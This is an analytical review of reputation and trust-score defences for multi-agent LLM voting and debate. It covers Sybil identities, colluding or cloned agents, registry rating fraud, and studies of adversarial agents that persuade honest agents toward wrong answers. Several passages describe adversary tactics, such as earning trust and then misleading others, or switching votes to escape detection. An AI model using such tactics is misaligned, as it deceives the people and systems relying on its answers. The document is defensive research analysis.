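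The verifier was much more sensitive on MATH, where it gave low ratings to 98% of attacking answers but also to 45% of the rest. Many of that 45% were probably wrong, since the questions were hard. Reducing the weight of a wrong answer is useful for the vote whether or not the agent that gave it is malicious. This helps explain how MiniRep could do well on MATH while failing to identify most attackers.

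Zhang and colleagues left two kinds of attack out of the training data, one that changes an arithmetic operation and one that changes a boundary value. MiniRep scored 61.0% and 62.4% against them on MATH, compared with an average of 62.1% against the other five. This is good evidence that the verifier had not merely memorised the attacks it was trained on. But both new attacks make a small, fixed kind of change to an honest answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker that has access to the verifier and keeps revising a wrong answer until it passes.

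With the team of seven strong and three weak agents, MiniRep beat every other method on MATH in all 28 conditions, but these wins are not independent evidence because every condition uses the same 100 questions. A score of about 62% on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, and repeating those questions under other attacks removes only part of that uncertainty.

Finally, these tests did not include debate, so an attacker could not raise its support score by changing an honest agent's mind. In a debate, each agent that an attacker persuaded would add support to the wrong answer. It would also enlarge the group behind that answer, and group size is one of the verifier's inputs.

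## Copies, coalitions and fresh identities

A trust score treats each identity as a separate source, with its own errors and a record that stays with it. This assumption can fail in four ways. Suppose four of ten agents submit the wrong centre, (3, 1), for the circle. They may be copies of one model that all make the same unintended sign error. They may be colluding agents whose separate owners have agreed to support (3, 1). One person may have registered all four, which is a Sybil attack. Or one of them may have earned a bad score last month and come back under a new name.

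The votes look the same in all of these cases, but the remedies differ. Using a wider range of models reduces shared errors but doesn't prevent collusion. Checking who owns each agent can expose a Sybil attack, but not copies of one model run by unrelated owners.

### How many independent votes a team has

Count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every vote has variance v and every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the share of right votes among n agents has variance

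(v/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With m independent votes the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten agents with ρ = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5 ≈ 1.8 independent votes. Adding more agents with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. With ρ = 0.1, ten agents are worth about 5.3 independent votes. The nine model judges mentioned at the start, which were worth about two votes, correspond to a correlation of about 0.44.

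The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. Suppose nine agents are each right 80% of the time on two-answer questions, with a correlation of 0.5. If they all give one shared answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right 89% of the time. If each agent instead copies a common source about 71% of the time, independently of whether the others do, the majority is right only 81% of the time, because most of the agents then copy the source on nearly every question.

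### Measured correlations between models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compares up to 349 models, reports that two models often choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed on errors more often when they shared characteristics or were more accurate. More accurate agents may therefore add fewer independent votes than their accuracy suggests. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated a connection. Rozza and colleagues, by contrast, found no extra agreement within model families, but they tested only nine small models.

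In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right 70% of the time, would form a correct majority on 95% of two-answer questions.

At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that no rule can recover those answers without outside supervision. The failure of an equal vote doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Rozza and colleagues learned weights without an answer key, and those weights still recovered the right answer on about half of the questions where it did not get the most votes.

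The highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and reports correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent votes. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the mean almost unchanged, at 0.78. But forecast errors can be correlated even when the forecasters reason well. If two forecasters give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, both are off by 0.7. The figure therefore probably overstates how often the models share a misconception.

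### A cap on copies

MiniRep limits the combined weight of a clone group, meaning all agents that run on the same model. If a group has m members and the largest weight among them is p, the group's total weight cannot exceed

p · (1 + 0.15(√m − 1)).

Three copies with a weight of 1 each therefore count as 1.11 votes, and MiniRep reduces each copy's weight to 0.37. If the copies' weights add up to less than the cap, MiniRep does not change them. Under the effective-number formula, 1.11 votes from three agents correspond to a correlation of 0.85. The cap rises without limit as copies are added, but slowly. Ten equal copies count as 1.32 votes and a hundred as 2.35.

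The cap also takes weight from honest copies. One of Zhang and colleagues' teams has ten agents. Seven run on the team's three strongest models, in groups of three, two and two, and the other three each run on a different, weaker model. If all ten start with equal weights, the cap reduces the seven strong agents to a combined 3.2 votes and leaves the three weak ones with 3. The strong agents then have to regain the lost weight through their records.

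Under the cap, a coalition's share of the vote depends on which models its members run. The table shows the share held by three colluders in this team, again with equal starting weights. Without the cap they would always have 30%.

| Models the three colluders run | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| All three copies of one model | 18% |
| One agent from each of the three shared models | 23% |
| Two of the three copies, and one agent with a model of its own | 28% |
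| Three agents, each with a model that no other agent runs | 48% |

The cap works well against colluders that all use one model. It makes things worse if each colluder uses a model that nobody else has chosen, because only honest agents then lose weight. An attacker who knows the rule can exploit it by picking three good but unpopular models.

Zhang and colleagues tested coalitions that used more than one model. In one test on MATH, two copies of the strongest model colluded with an agent running a model no other agent used, and the three supported the same wrong answer with different responses. MiniRep scored 73%, down from 79% without the attack, while the best other method scored 55%. The cap can explain little of that lead, since it lowers such a coalition's share only from 30% to 28%. The verifier, which checks each current answer, is a more likely explanation.

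A test on GoEmotions used three colluders, one from each of the three strongest models, that searched for the most damaging wrong answer. Under this attack, MiniRep's F1 was 33.0, below the Beta score's 35.8. MiniRep's F1 was also lower without the attack, and the two methods lost similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues never tested MiniRep's cap of three selected agents per model by itself. The cap had no effect in at least three of the four line-ups, because none of those line-ups had more than three agents from the same model.

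### Who knows which model an agent runs?

The cap requires a correct list of which agents share a model. A company that runs all ten agents itself has this list because it pays for the calls. When outsiders supply the agents, the system relies on what the owners declare. If an owner registers three copies of one model as three different models, they count as three votes instead of 1.11.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the list is available and suggest that an agent registry could supply it. Their example is ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single organisation controls. According to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, each registered agent is supposed to publish a file listing its services, its identities on other blockchains and the kinds of trust evidence it supports.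 They mention no dedicated field for the underlying model, and because the owner writes the file, any model name in it would be unverified. The standard also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working registry of such checks on the three blockchains they studied.

Even a truthful list can miss copies. Text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 would count as two groups, although their errors are almost identical. A system could instead group agents by how often they give the same wrong answer. This needs questions with known answers, and colluders who recognised those questions could answer them independently.

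### One operator, many identities

John Douceur described the Sybil attack in 2002. Zhang and colleagues cite him for the point that the attack is possible when identities are easy to create and there is no central authority.

Splitting one agent into several gives its owner more influence in a weighted vote. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a log-odds weight of 2.2. Ten honest agents that are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 8.5 and outvote it. If its owner runs the same agent under five names, the five have equally good records and a combined weight of 11, enough to outvote all ten. Every score in this example is accurate, but the rule fails because it counts one source's answer five times.

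False identities are even more useful when agents rate one another, since they can also supply ratings. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) studied whether a scoring rule can prevent this. Jonathan Traupman summarises its main result as showing that any system with symmetric scores is theoretically open to Sybil attacks. Scores are symmetric if swapping the agents' names, while keeping the pattern of ratings, only swaps their scores.

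An attacker can create one false identity for every agent in the system and have the false identities rate one another exactly as the real agents do. One false identity then has the same position in the copy as the most trusted agent has in the original. A symmetric rule scores agents only by their position in the pattern of ratings, so it must give these two the same score. The attack works only if the attacker knows the pattern of ratings and can create enough identities, and if the rule counts the false identities' ratings like any others. EigenTrust has this weakness if no agents are trusted in advance.

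The result does not cover scores based on an answer key, because praise from partners can't make a false identity's answers correct. To score well, the attacker must run a good model under each name.

Asymmetric rules, which treat some agents differently from others, can avoid this result. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) credits Cheng and Friedman with showing that some of these rules are Sybil-proof. One asymmetric approach measures trust as a flow from an agent that the operator already trusts. If that agent has given C a rating of 0.2, and nobody else vouches for C or its false identities, each of them can receive at most 0.2 in trust, however highly they rate one another.

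This may still not be enough for a vote. If the system calculates each flow separately, ten false identities behind C can each score 0.2, which gives their votes a total weight of 2. A voting system has to limit their total weight as well as their individual scores.

### Leaving a bad record behind

A low trust score penalizes an agent only while it keeps its name. Under the Beta score, an agent with 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones scores 0.26, but it can return to 0.5 by registering again under a new name. To remove this incentive, the system has to give newcomers no more trust than it gives the agents it is meant to punish, so honest newcomers also start with low trust.

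Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that cooperation can survive easy name changes if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they earn a reputation. They proved that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one. Their theorem applies to a large population whose members repeatedly meet at random, take part for a limited time, can change identity, and occasionally make mistakes. Players who never made mistakes could deter cheating by threatening to end all cooperation after a single bad act, but occasional mistakes would eventually trigger that threat.

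The theorem is about pairs of players who can cheat each other, so it applies to voting teams only by analogy. In a voting team, the equivalent of dues is the number of questions a newcomer must answer while it has little influence on the result, which depends on the scoring rule. If the rule uses log-odds weights and starts each agent with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer, five right answers are enough to earn a large weight, and an attacker can repeat this as often as it likes.

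A new agent must do far more to gain influence under MiniRep. Suppose an honest agent joins a team whose established members have averaged 0.8 on both of MiniRep's long-term measures over 30 questions. Leaving aside deductions for suspicion, the newcomer starts with about one eight-thousandth of an established member's record weight. If it performs as well as they do, it has 6% of an established member's weight after 10 answers and 41% after 30. A flagged attacker recovers faster than this under its old name, so the rule discourages name changes, but it also leaves an honest newcomer with little say for dozens of questions.

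Making new identities harder to get can reduce this problem. Traupman mentions requiring new users to spend computing time or pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated registration. A fee equal to the earnings from 10 questions would take 1% of an honest agent's income over 1,000 questions, but half the income of an attacker that changes its name every 20 questions. Like a deposit, the fee does not stop an attacker that gains more than the fee from a single wrong answer.

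The operator could also allow each person or company only one identity and refuse to replace it. This removes the reason to distrust newcomers, but someone then has to check who the applicants are.

### Ratings in an open registry

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback and one for independent checks. A feedback record contains a number and two free-form labels for what the number measures. It can also link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment, but this is optional. The feedback registry prevents an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating the agent. Anyone else can rate it, and because new identities are easy to create, the owner can do so from a second wallet.

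The registry can return the average rating from reviewers the user selects, but it doesn't set an official trust score and leaves better scoring to outside services. The specification warns that an average over all reviewers is vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

Xiong and colleagues collected all feedback on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. To find Sybil reviewers, they identified the wallet that first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same source.

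| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

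Shared funding is strong evidence of a link but not proof of fraud. Xiong and colleagues excluded money that came from smart contracts, but an exchange that pays customers from an ordinary wallet could still make strangers look connected. A careful attacker could also avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different source. But the reviewers' behaviour supports the finding. In the largest groups, they went through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels, which looks more like automated rating than independent opinion.

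Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 points on Base. Most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no independent ratings for comparison.

The simple average is easy to manipulate because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one new rating of (n + 1)τ − nm changes the average to τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records and an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but the median agent would still need only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

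Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median or a trimmed average, which a few extreme ratings cannot move far. An attacker can still control the median by supplying about half of the ratings. At the price on Base, 1,552 additional records would cost about four dollars. Xiong and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting the influence of each person or organisation instead of each address, for example by capping the total contribution of wallets with a common funder.

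A cap by owner covers cases that MiniRep's cap by model misses, such as one owner running agents on several models. The cap by model covers copies of the same model that belong to different owners. Neither cap covers independent owners who collude using different models.

Counting identities per wallet is an unreliable way to find owners. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the registered agents, but some large holders only distribute identities. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Many registrations also have no working agent. Only 3% to 15% of the registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that declared a service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity.

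Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verified payment or task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment that the agents' usual payment system relies on, so the rule would exclude most current feedback. An operator could still pay its own agent from a second wallet and lose only the transaction fee. Feedback therefore has to cost more as its influence grows. For example, reviewers could put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating.

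A bad record is also easy to leave behind. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension, would link an agent's identities on different blockchains, which ERC-8004 does not do, and keep penalties in force after the owner removes a link. This works only for identities the owner chooses to link, so an owner can still start again with an unlinked one. Owners can also sell a good record, because each identity is a transferable token with the feedback attached. An attacker who wants a trusted agent can buy one instead of answering honestly for 30 questions.

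## Persuasive adversaries and the comparison with majority vote

A trust score determines how much an agent's own vote counts. In a debate, an adversary can also change the votes of honest agents, and lowering the adversary's weight afterwards does not change those votes back.

### Seven agents and two conversions

Seven agents answer a question with two possible answers. Four honest agents start with the right answer, while two honest agents and an adversary start with the wrong one. The right answer would win a majority vote on these initial answers by 4 to 3. During the debate, the adversary persuades two of the four to switch, and the wrong answer wins the final vote by 5 to 2.

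Even if the system identifies the adversary and gives it a weight of zero, the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2. Removing the adversary's vote changes the margin by one, but each agent the adversary persuades changes it by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it.

Good records among the honest agents may not help either, since an agent persuaded to switch to the wrong answer adds its weight to that answer. In the last row of the table, the four agents that started with the right answer have each been right 80% of the time, and the other two honest agents 60%. Each entry gives the total for the right answer first.

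| How the system counts | Initial answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 4 to 3 | 2 to 5 |
| Adversary's weight is zero | 4 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Adversary's weight is zero, log-odds weights for the rest | 5.5 to 0.8 | 2.8 to 3.6 |

The adversary can also protect its own score by converting two agents to the wrong answer and then switching to the right one itself. The wrong answer still wins by 4 to 3. If the system marks the final answers against an answer key, the adversary's score rises and the scores of the two agents it misled fall. This strategy requires one more conversion than if the adversary voted for the wrong answer.

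Repeating the trick makes the scores increasingly misleading. Suppose the adversary and the two agents had each been right on 16 of 20 questions, and the adversary then misleads the same two agents on ten more. The adversary has now been right on 26 of 30 questions, and each agent on 16 of 30. If votes are weighted by the log-odds of the Beta scores, the adversary's vote counts about 13 times as much as either agent's. The two agents' low scores correctly describe how often they are right after a debate, but don't show that both answer well alone.

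### What a single persuader achieved

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of how much one persuasive agent can mislead a team. Teams of three agents answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. Two agents tried to answer correctly, and the third argued for a wrong answer assigned by the experimenters. The agents gave initial answers, revised them over two more rounds, and then took a majority vote. The adversary lowered the team's accuracy by 10% to almost 40%.

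Part of that loss comes from having one wrong vote out of three. To exclude this part, the table compares the vote on the initial answers with the vote on the final ones, since both include the adversary's wrong vote. It also shows the change in the share of other agents that agreed with the adversary. The figures are averages over the four benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in team accuracy | Change in agreement with the adversary |
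|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −24.4 | +35.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −18.8 | +39.2 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | −13.4 | +23.5 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −11.2 | +19.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | −7.8 |

Four of the five models lost accuracy on every benchmark as the debate went on, but the GPT-4o agents moved away from the adversary. The adversary and the honest agents appear to have run on the same model in each test, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o argued poorly or judged arguments well. But when the GPT-4o adversary wrote several arguments and a second model picked the most convincing, a gain of 2.6 points on the misconceptions benchmark became a loss of 5.0.

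Longer debates didn't help the teams recover. Amayuelas and colleagues ran up to nine rounds and found that agents kept the wrong answer once they had adopted it. Teams of up to six agents were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by a similar proportion from round to round. Warning the honest agents that an adversary might be present helped most models but not all.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report similar damage in *When collaboration fails*. A single adversary lowered accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Neither more agents, more rounds nor simple defensive instructions reliably reduced the harm. Letting the adversary look up documents could make its arguments more credible even when the documents were poor.

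A larger team offers limited protection against a persuasive adversary. Suppose 70% of the honest agents start with the right answer to a two-answer question, and each of them gives it up with probability x after reading the adversary's argument. The share with the right answer falls to 0.7(1 − x), which is below one half if x exceeds about 29%. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the team, because every agent can read the same message.

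### Persuasion without an adversary

Agents also talk one another out of right answers when nobody intends it. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared majority votes before and after two rounds of debate in ten teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Benchmark | Average change after debate | Teams that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | −3.4 points | 10 of 10 |
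| General knowledge | −3.4 points | 7 of 10 |
| School mathematics | +0.3 points | 4 of 10 |

The worst result was for a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents, whose accuracy on general knowledge fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Many of the other changes are within the margin of error. Wynn and colleagues found that agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Instructions that offered agents a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce these switches.

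Debate helped much more on logic puzzles about who is lying. Wu and colleagues found that it raised the share of puzzles teams solved completely from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. Their agents debated one character at a time and could check each claim against the others, which probably made sound arguments easier to recognise than on questions of general knowledge. Despite these gains, the agents rarely overturned a wrong majority, but the cases where they did had the strongest positive link with accuracy.

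Whether debate beats an initial vote therefore depends heavily on the task. Even where debate raises accuracy a little, it can make the remaining errors harder for a trust score to correct. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied teams of three copies of one model. In a control condition called reflection, each agent reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers. The table gives results after three rounds, on questions with a known answer.

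| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the initial vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers after debate, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

The accuracy gain for Llama was not statistically significant, but unanimous errors became more common with all three models. No set of positive weights can change a unanimous vote, so a trust score cannot help once debate has persuaded the last agent with the right answer to join the others. If even one agent keeps the right answer, a large enough weight could let it win.

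Batra and colleagues also ran twelve rounds on questions where the agents had disagreed at first. By the end, 94–99% of the debating teams were unanimous, compared with about 36% of teams whose agents reflected alone. By the effective-number formula used earlier for copies of one model, three debating agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, while agents that reflected alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. Agreement also makes scores harder to learn, because agents that submit the same final answer all get the same mark.

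### The closest test against a majority vote

Few studies compare trust scores with a majority vote among agents that can influence one another. The closest is *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, which compares its coordinating model with a majority vote over the same five agents, three of them adversaries, after the agents have exchanged answers.

On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics from the MMLU benchmark, the coordinator with trust scores did best and majority vote came second. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, majority vote did best and the coordinator with trust scores came second. Both methods beat a coordinator without scores, a single faithful agent, and a method that picks the answer most similar to the others on both benchmarks. Each comparison used only 100 questions, so small differences could be due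 to chance.

A majority vote did surprisingly well when most of the agents were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that adversaries sometimes ended with the right answer. They suggest that an adversary may have misled the others and then switched to avoid detection, like the adversary in the seven-agent example, or that the faithful agents may have persuaded it. In one logged question whose right answer was D, none of the five agents started with D. By the end, two agents had answered D and two had answered C, and the coordinator chose C.

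Their discussion of limitations supports the second reason. They write that the adversaries usually became easier to influence after several rounds, whereas Amayuelas and colleagues reminded their adversary after every round to keep its assigned answer. An adversary that honest agents can win over is a much weaker test of a voting rule, and it favours the majority vote because each adversary that gives in adds a correct vote.

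### Why the majority vote won on GSM8K

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute their loss on GSM8K to the judge that divides the credit. They argue that it makes more mistakes on long calculations, which distort the trust scores so much that the coordinator sometimes favours an adversary. This may be part of the explanation, but the MMLU questions also require mathematics, and the published scores for Qwen on GSM8K did separate the faithful agents from the adversaries.

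The form of the answers may matter more. GSM8K answers are numbers, so three adversaries that each introduce their own error will often submit three different wrong numbers, leaving two faithful agents that agree with the most common answer. A four-option question has only three wrong answers. If three adversaries choose among them at random, the two faithful agents win outright only when all three choices differ, which happens on 22% of questions. They tie on 67% and lose on 11%. Adversaries that coordinated on one wrong number would remove the majority vote's advantage on GSM8K.

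The comparison also changes two things at once, because the majority vote ignores trust scores and counts answers directly instead of asking a small language model, the coordinator, to write one. On GSM8K, giving the coordinator scores improved results, but replacing it with a majority vote improved them more. A weighted vote that used the same scores would show whether the weighting or the coordinator caused the shortfall, but Ebrahimi and colleagues do not report one for agents that communicate.

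### More adversaries and different connections

On the MMLU questions, Ebrahimi and colleagues varied the number of adversaries from one to four. Accuracy with trust scores stayed between about 29% and 33%, while the methods without scores never exceeded 24%. They interpret the steady result as resistance to attack. But random guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so the coordinator was never far above chance. Its accuracy also hardly improved when there was only one adversary, which suggests that it made little use of the additional honest agents.

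Accuracy also depended on the number of links between agents, and it stopped rising at six links and fell above seven. The coordinator with scores was about ten points ahead of the other methods and lost less accuracy as links were added. This fits the view that more communication gives adversaries more opportunities, although longer logs also make the judge's work harder.

In another arrangement, the system placed the agents in a chain ordered by trust score, and each agent could communicate only with its neighbours. The table compares this chain with random links when three of the five agents were adversaries. It shows the percentage accuracy of the coordinator with trust scores and, in brackets, its lead in percentage points over a coordinator without them.

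| Benchmark and model | Random links | Chain ordered by score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 | 35.5 (+15) | 44.0 (+16) |
| MMLU, Mistral | 21.0 (+9) | 32.0 (+6) |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 | 43.0 (+25.5) | 52.0 (+10) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 | 47.5 (+8) | 43.0 (+20) |
| GSM8K, Mistral | 12.0 (+6) | 13.0 (+11) |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 | 75.5 (+10.5) | 60.0 (+10) |

The chain did better on MMLU with all three models, by 8.5 to 11 points. On GSM8K it did worse with two of them, including a drop of 15.5 points with Qwen. Restricting communication can protect honest agents from an adversary, but it also prevents them from passing on a correct calculation.

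Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested a chain with four adversaries and one faithful agent, and again their method did best. The system with trust scores ordered its chain by score, while the others used an unordered chain, so the result reflects the ordering as well as the way the system combined the answers.

Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that people, or models trained specifically to deceive, could behave in more sophisticated ways than their small, prompted adversaries.

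### Counting votes before the debate

The simplest protection against persuasion is to count the answers that agents give before they read one another's arguments. In the seven-agent example, this gives the right answer by 4 to 3 without any trust scores. It also works well with scoring agents on their initial answers. The two agents that the adversary persuaded keep their good scores because they were right at first. If the adversary gives the right initial answer to protect its own score, it adds a vote for the right answer, which then wins 5 to 2.

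If the system counts final answers but bases trust scores only on initial ones, this protection disappears, because the adversary can earn trust with its initial answers and then mislead the other agents in the discussion. The scores would also overrate agents that answer well alone but give in easily.

Counting initial answers means giving up whatever the team would have gained from debate. Let g be the number of percentage points that debate adds to the initial vote when every agent is honest, and d the number it takes away when an adversary takes part. If an adversary is present on a fraction q of questions, debate raises accuracy on average only if

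(1 − q) · g > q · d, or q < g/(g + d).

If g is Batra and colleagues' gain of 1.2 points and d is Amayuelas and colleagues' average loss of 11.2 to 24.4 points, debate helps on average only when an adversary is present on fewer than about 5% to 10% of questions. On Wu and colleagues' puzzles with six characters, debate raised accuracy by 40.7 points. With that gain as g and d = 24.4, debate would help on average as long as an adversary took part in fewer than about 63% of debates. These figures combine different models and tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

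A system can also keep the debate and use the initial vote to check it. If the winning answer changes during the debate, as it does in the seven-agent example, the system can send the question to an inspector or a person. In Batra and colleagues' teams that started with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, the final answer differed from the initial majority on 17–27% of questions. An inspector would have to examine these cases, and in some of them the debate would have corrected the majority's mistake. The check also misses debates that strengthen a wrong initial majority.

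### Tracing who changed whom

The system needs to track each agent's influence as well as its accuracy to hold an adversary responsible for the votes it changes. It could log every time an agent switches between a right and a wrong answer, along with the messages that agent had just read. An agent whose messages often come before switches from right to wrong would get a low influence score, even if its own final answers were correct.

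Blame is hard to assign because agents usually read several messages at once. In the seven-agent example, two honest agents and the adversary all start by supporting the wrong answer. If the system divides the blame for the two conversions equally, each of the three is blamed for two thirds of a conversion. The adversary should accumulate more blame than agents that are wrong only occasionally, but only over many questions.

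A more precise method is to rerun a converted agent's turn with one message removed and see whether it still switches. For two converted agents and three suspect messages, this takes six reruns. This method fails when two messages would each have been enough, because removing either one changes nothing. Testing every combination of messages solves this problem, just as the Shapley value considers every combination of team members to divide a reward, but three messages have eight combinations for each converted agent.

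Asking agents whose argument changed their minds takes less compute. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated diagnoses, and the experimenters counted whose reasoning each agent cited when it changed its diagnosis. Qwen-VL cited GPT-4.1 on 882 occasions and Grok-4.20-Fast on 324. Grok changed its diagnosis in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. Influence alone is therefore a poor measure of trustworthiness, and the system has to check whether each change improved the diagnosis.

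An agent's stated reason may also be unreliable. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, after they had read the other agents' messages but before they had written any reasoning. When forced to answer at that point, the agents gave their eventual new answer 48.5% to 65.4% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 12.6% to 35.4% under reflection. The explanation an agent writes afterwards may therefore justify a choice it has already made, and may not identify the message that caused it.

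A judge that reads the whole debate might do better, but persuasive arguments can mislead it too. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had one agent explain a true answer neutrally and another defend a false one forcefully. A judge running on the same model chose between them. In tests of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the judge sometimes chose the false answer, often with high confidence.

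Agarwal and Khanna measure this with a rate that gives confident mistakes more weight, dividing the judge's total confidence on the questions it got wrong by its total confidence on all questions. Suppose a judge is right on eight questions with a confidence of 0.5 and wrong on two with a confidence of 0.9. Its ordinary error rate is 20%, but its weighted rate is 1.8/5.8, or 31%. Filtering out grades with low confidence would remove this judge's correct decisions and keep its mistakes. Most models had their lowest weighted rate when both arguments were limited to 90–120 words. Limiting message length might therefore help somewhat, although the true answers in this test came without any attempt to persuade.

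If the system can measure influence reliably, it should use the result to decide which messages other agents receive. In the seven-agent example, withholding the adversary's message would prevent both conversions and leave the right answer ahead by 4 to 3. Reducing the weight of the adversary's vote after the debate would not. Lou and colleagues' DRF goes further and excludes agents with low reputations from the task. Neither approach stops an adversary whose influence record is still good.

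### What agents should see of one another

Trust scores can affect the debate itself if agents can see them. Batra and colleagues tested how a message's influence changed when they described its sender's record as strong or poor. They invented the records and kept the message the same. Suppose an agent would choose a peer's answer over its own 30% of the time when the peer's record is described as poor. The measured effects imply that describing the record as strong would raise this to about 43% for Qwen, 51% for Llama and 74% for Gemma.

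A stated record had more influence than professional status. With all three models, a message from a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than the same message with no description. Accurate scores could therefore help agents discount messages from an agent with a poor record. But an adversary that has built up a good score would have more influence over other agents' votes, and its own vote would count for more. Confidence seems to matter less than a record. When Wu and colleagues let agents see one another's confidence, accuracy did not change significantly.

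One compromise is to warn agents when another agent's score is low but never show them high scores. This warning would be more specific than the one Amayuelas and colleagues tried, because it would identify the suspect agent. It would not protect against an adversary whose score is still high, but it would not help that adversary either.

The system can also limit what the messages contain. For Qwen, Batra and colleagues found that other agents' reasoning alone multiplied the odds of switching by about 3.7, while their answers alone multiplied the odds by 1.8. If agents exchange only answers, an adversary loses its most effective means of persuasion, but honest agents can no longer point out specific mistakes. On the logic puzzles, that would probably remove much of the benefit of debate.

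Whatever the system shows, it is better to prevent an agent's conversion to a wrong answer than to try to reverse it. Batra and colleagues showed agents another agent's response labelled as their own previous response. This relabelling alone multiplied the odds of their choosing that response's answer by 2.1 to 3.7. An agent that has adopted a wrong answer sees it in the next round as its own, which may help explain why Amayuelas and colleagues' teams did not recover over nine rounds.

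### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here combines learned trust scores, several rounds of debate and a skilled persuader. Ebrahimi et al. use learned scores and let agents communicate, but their adversaries give in easily. Amayuelas et al. and Kraidia et al. test determined persuaders in teams without trust scores. Zhang et al. test attackers that first earn trust, but their agents never debate.

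A suitable experiment would let an adversary earn a high trust score and then argue for wrong answers over several rounds, after which it could change its own vote. Experimenters could run each debate once and count both the initial and the final answers, each with equal weights and with trust weights. Comparing the two counts of initial answers would show how much trust scores help when agents work alone, and comparing the two counts of final answers would show how much of that benefit remains after persuasion. A second set of debates, in which the agents can see the scores, would show how much more persuasive a good reputation makes the adversary.
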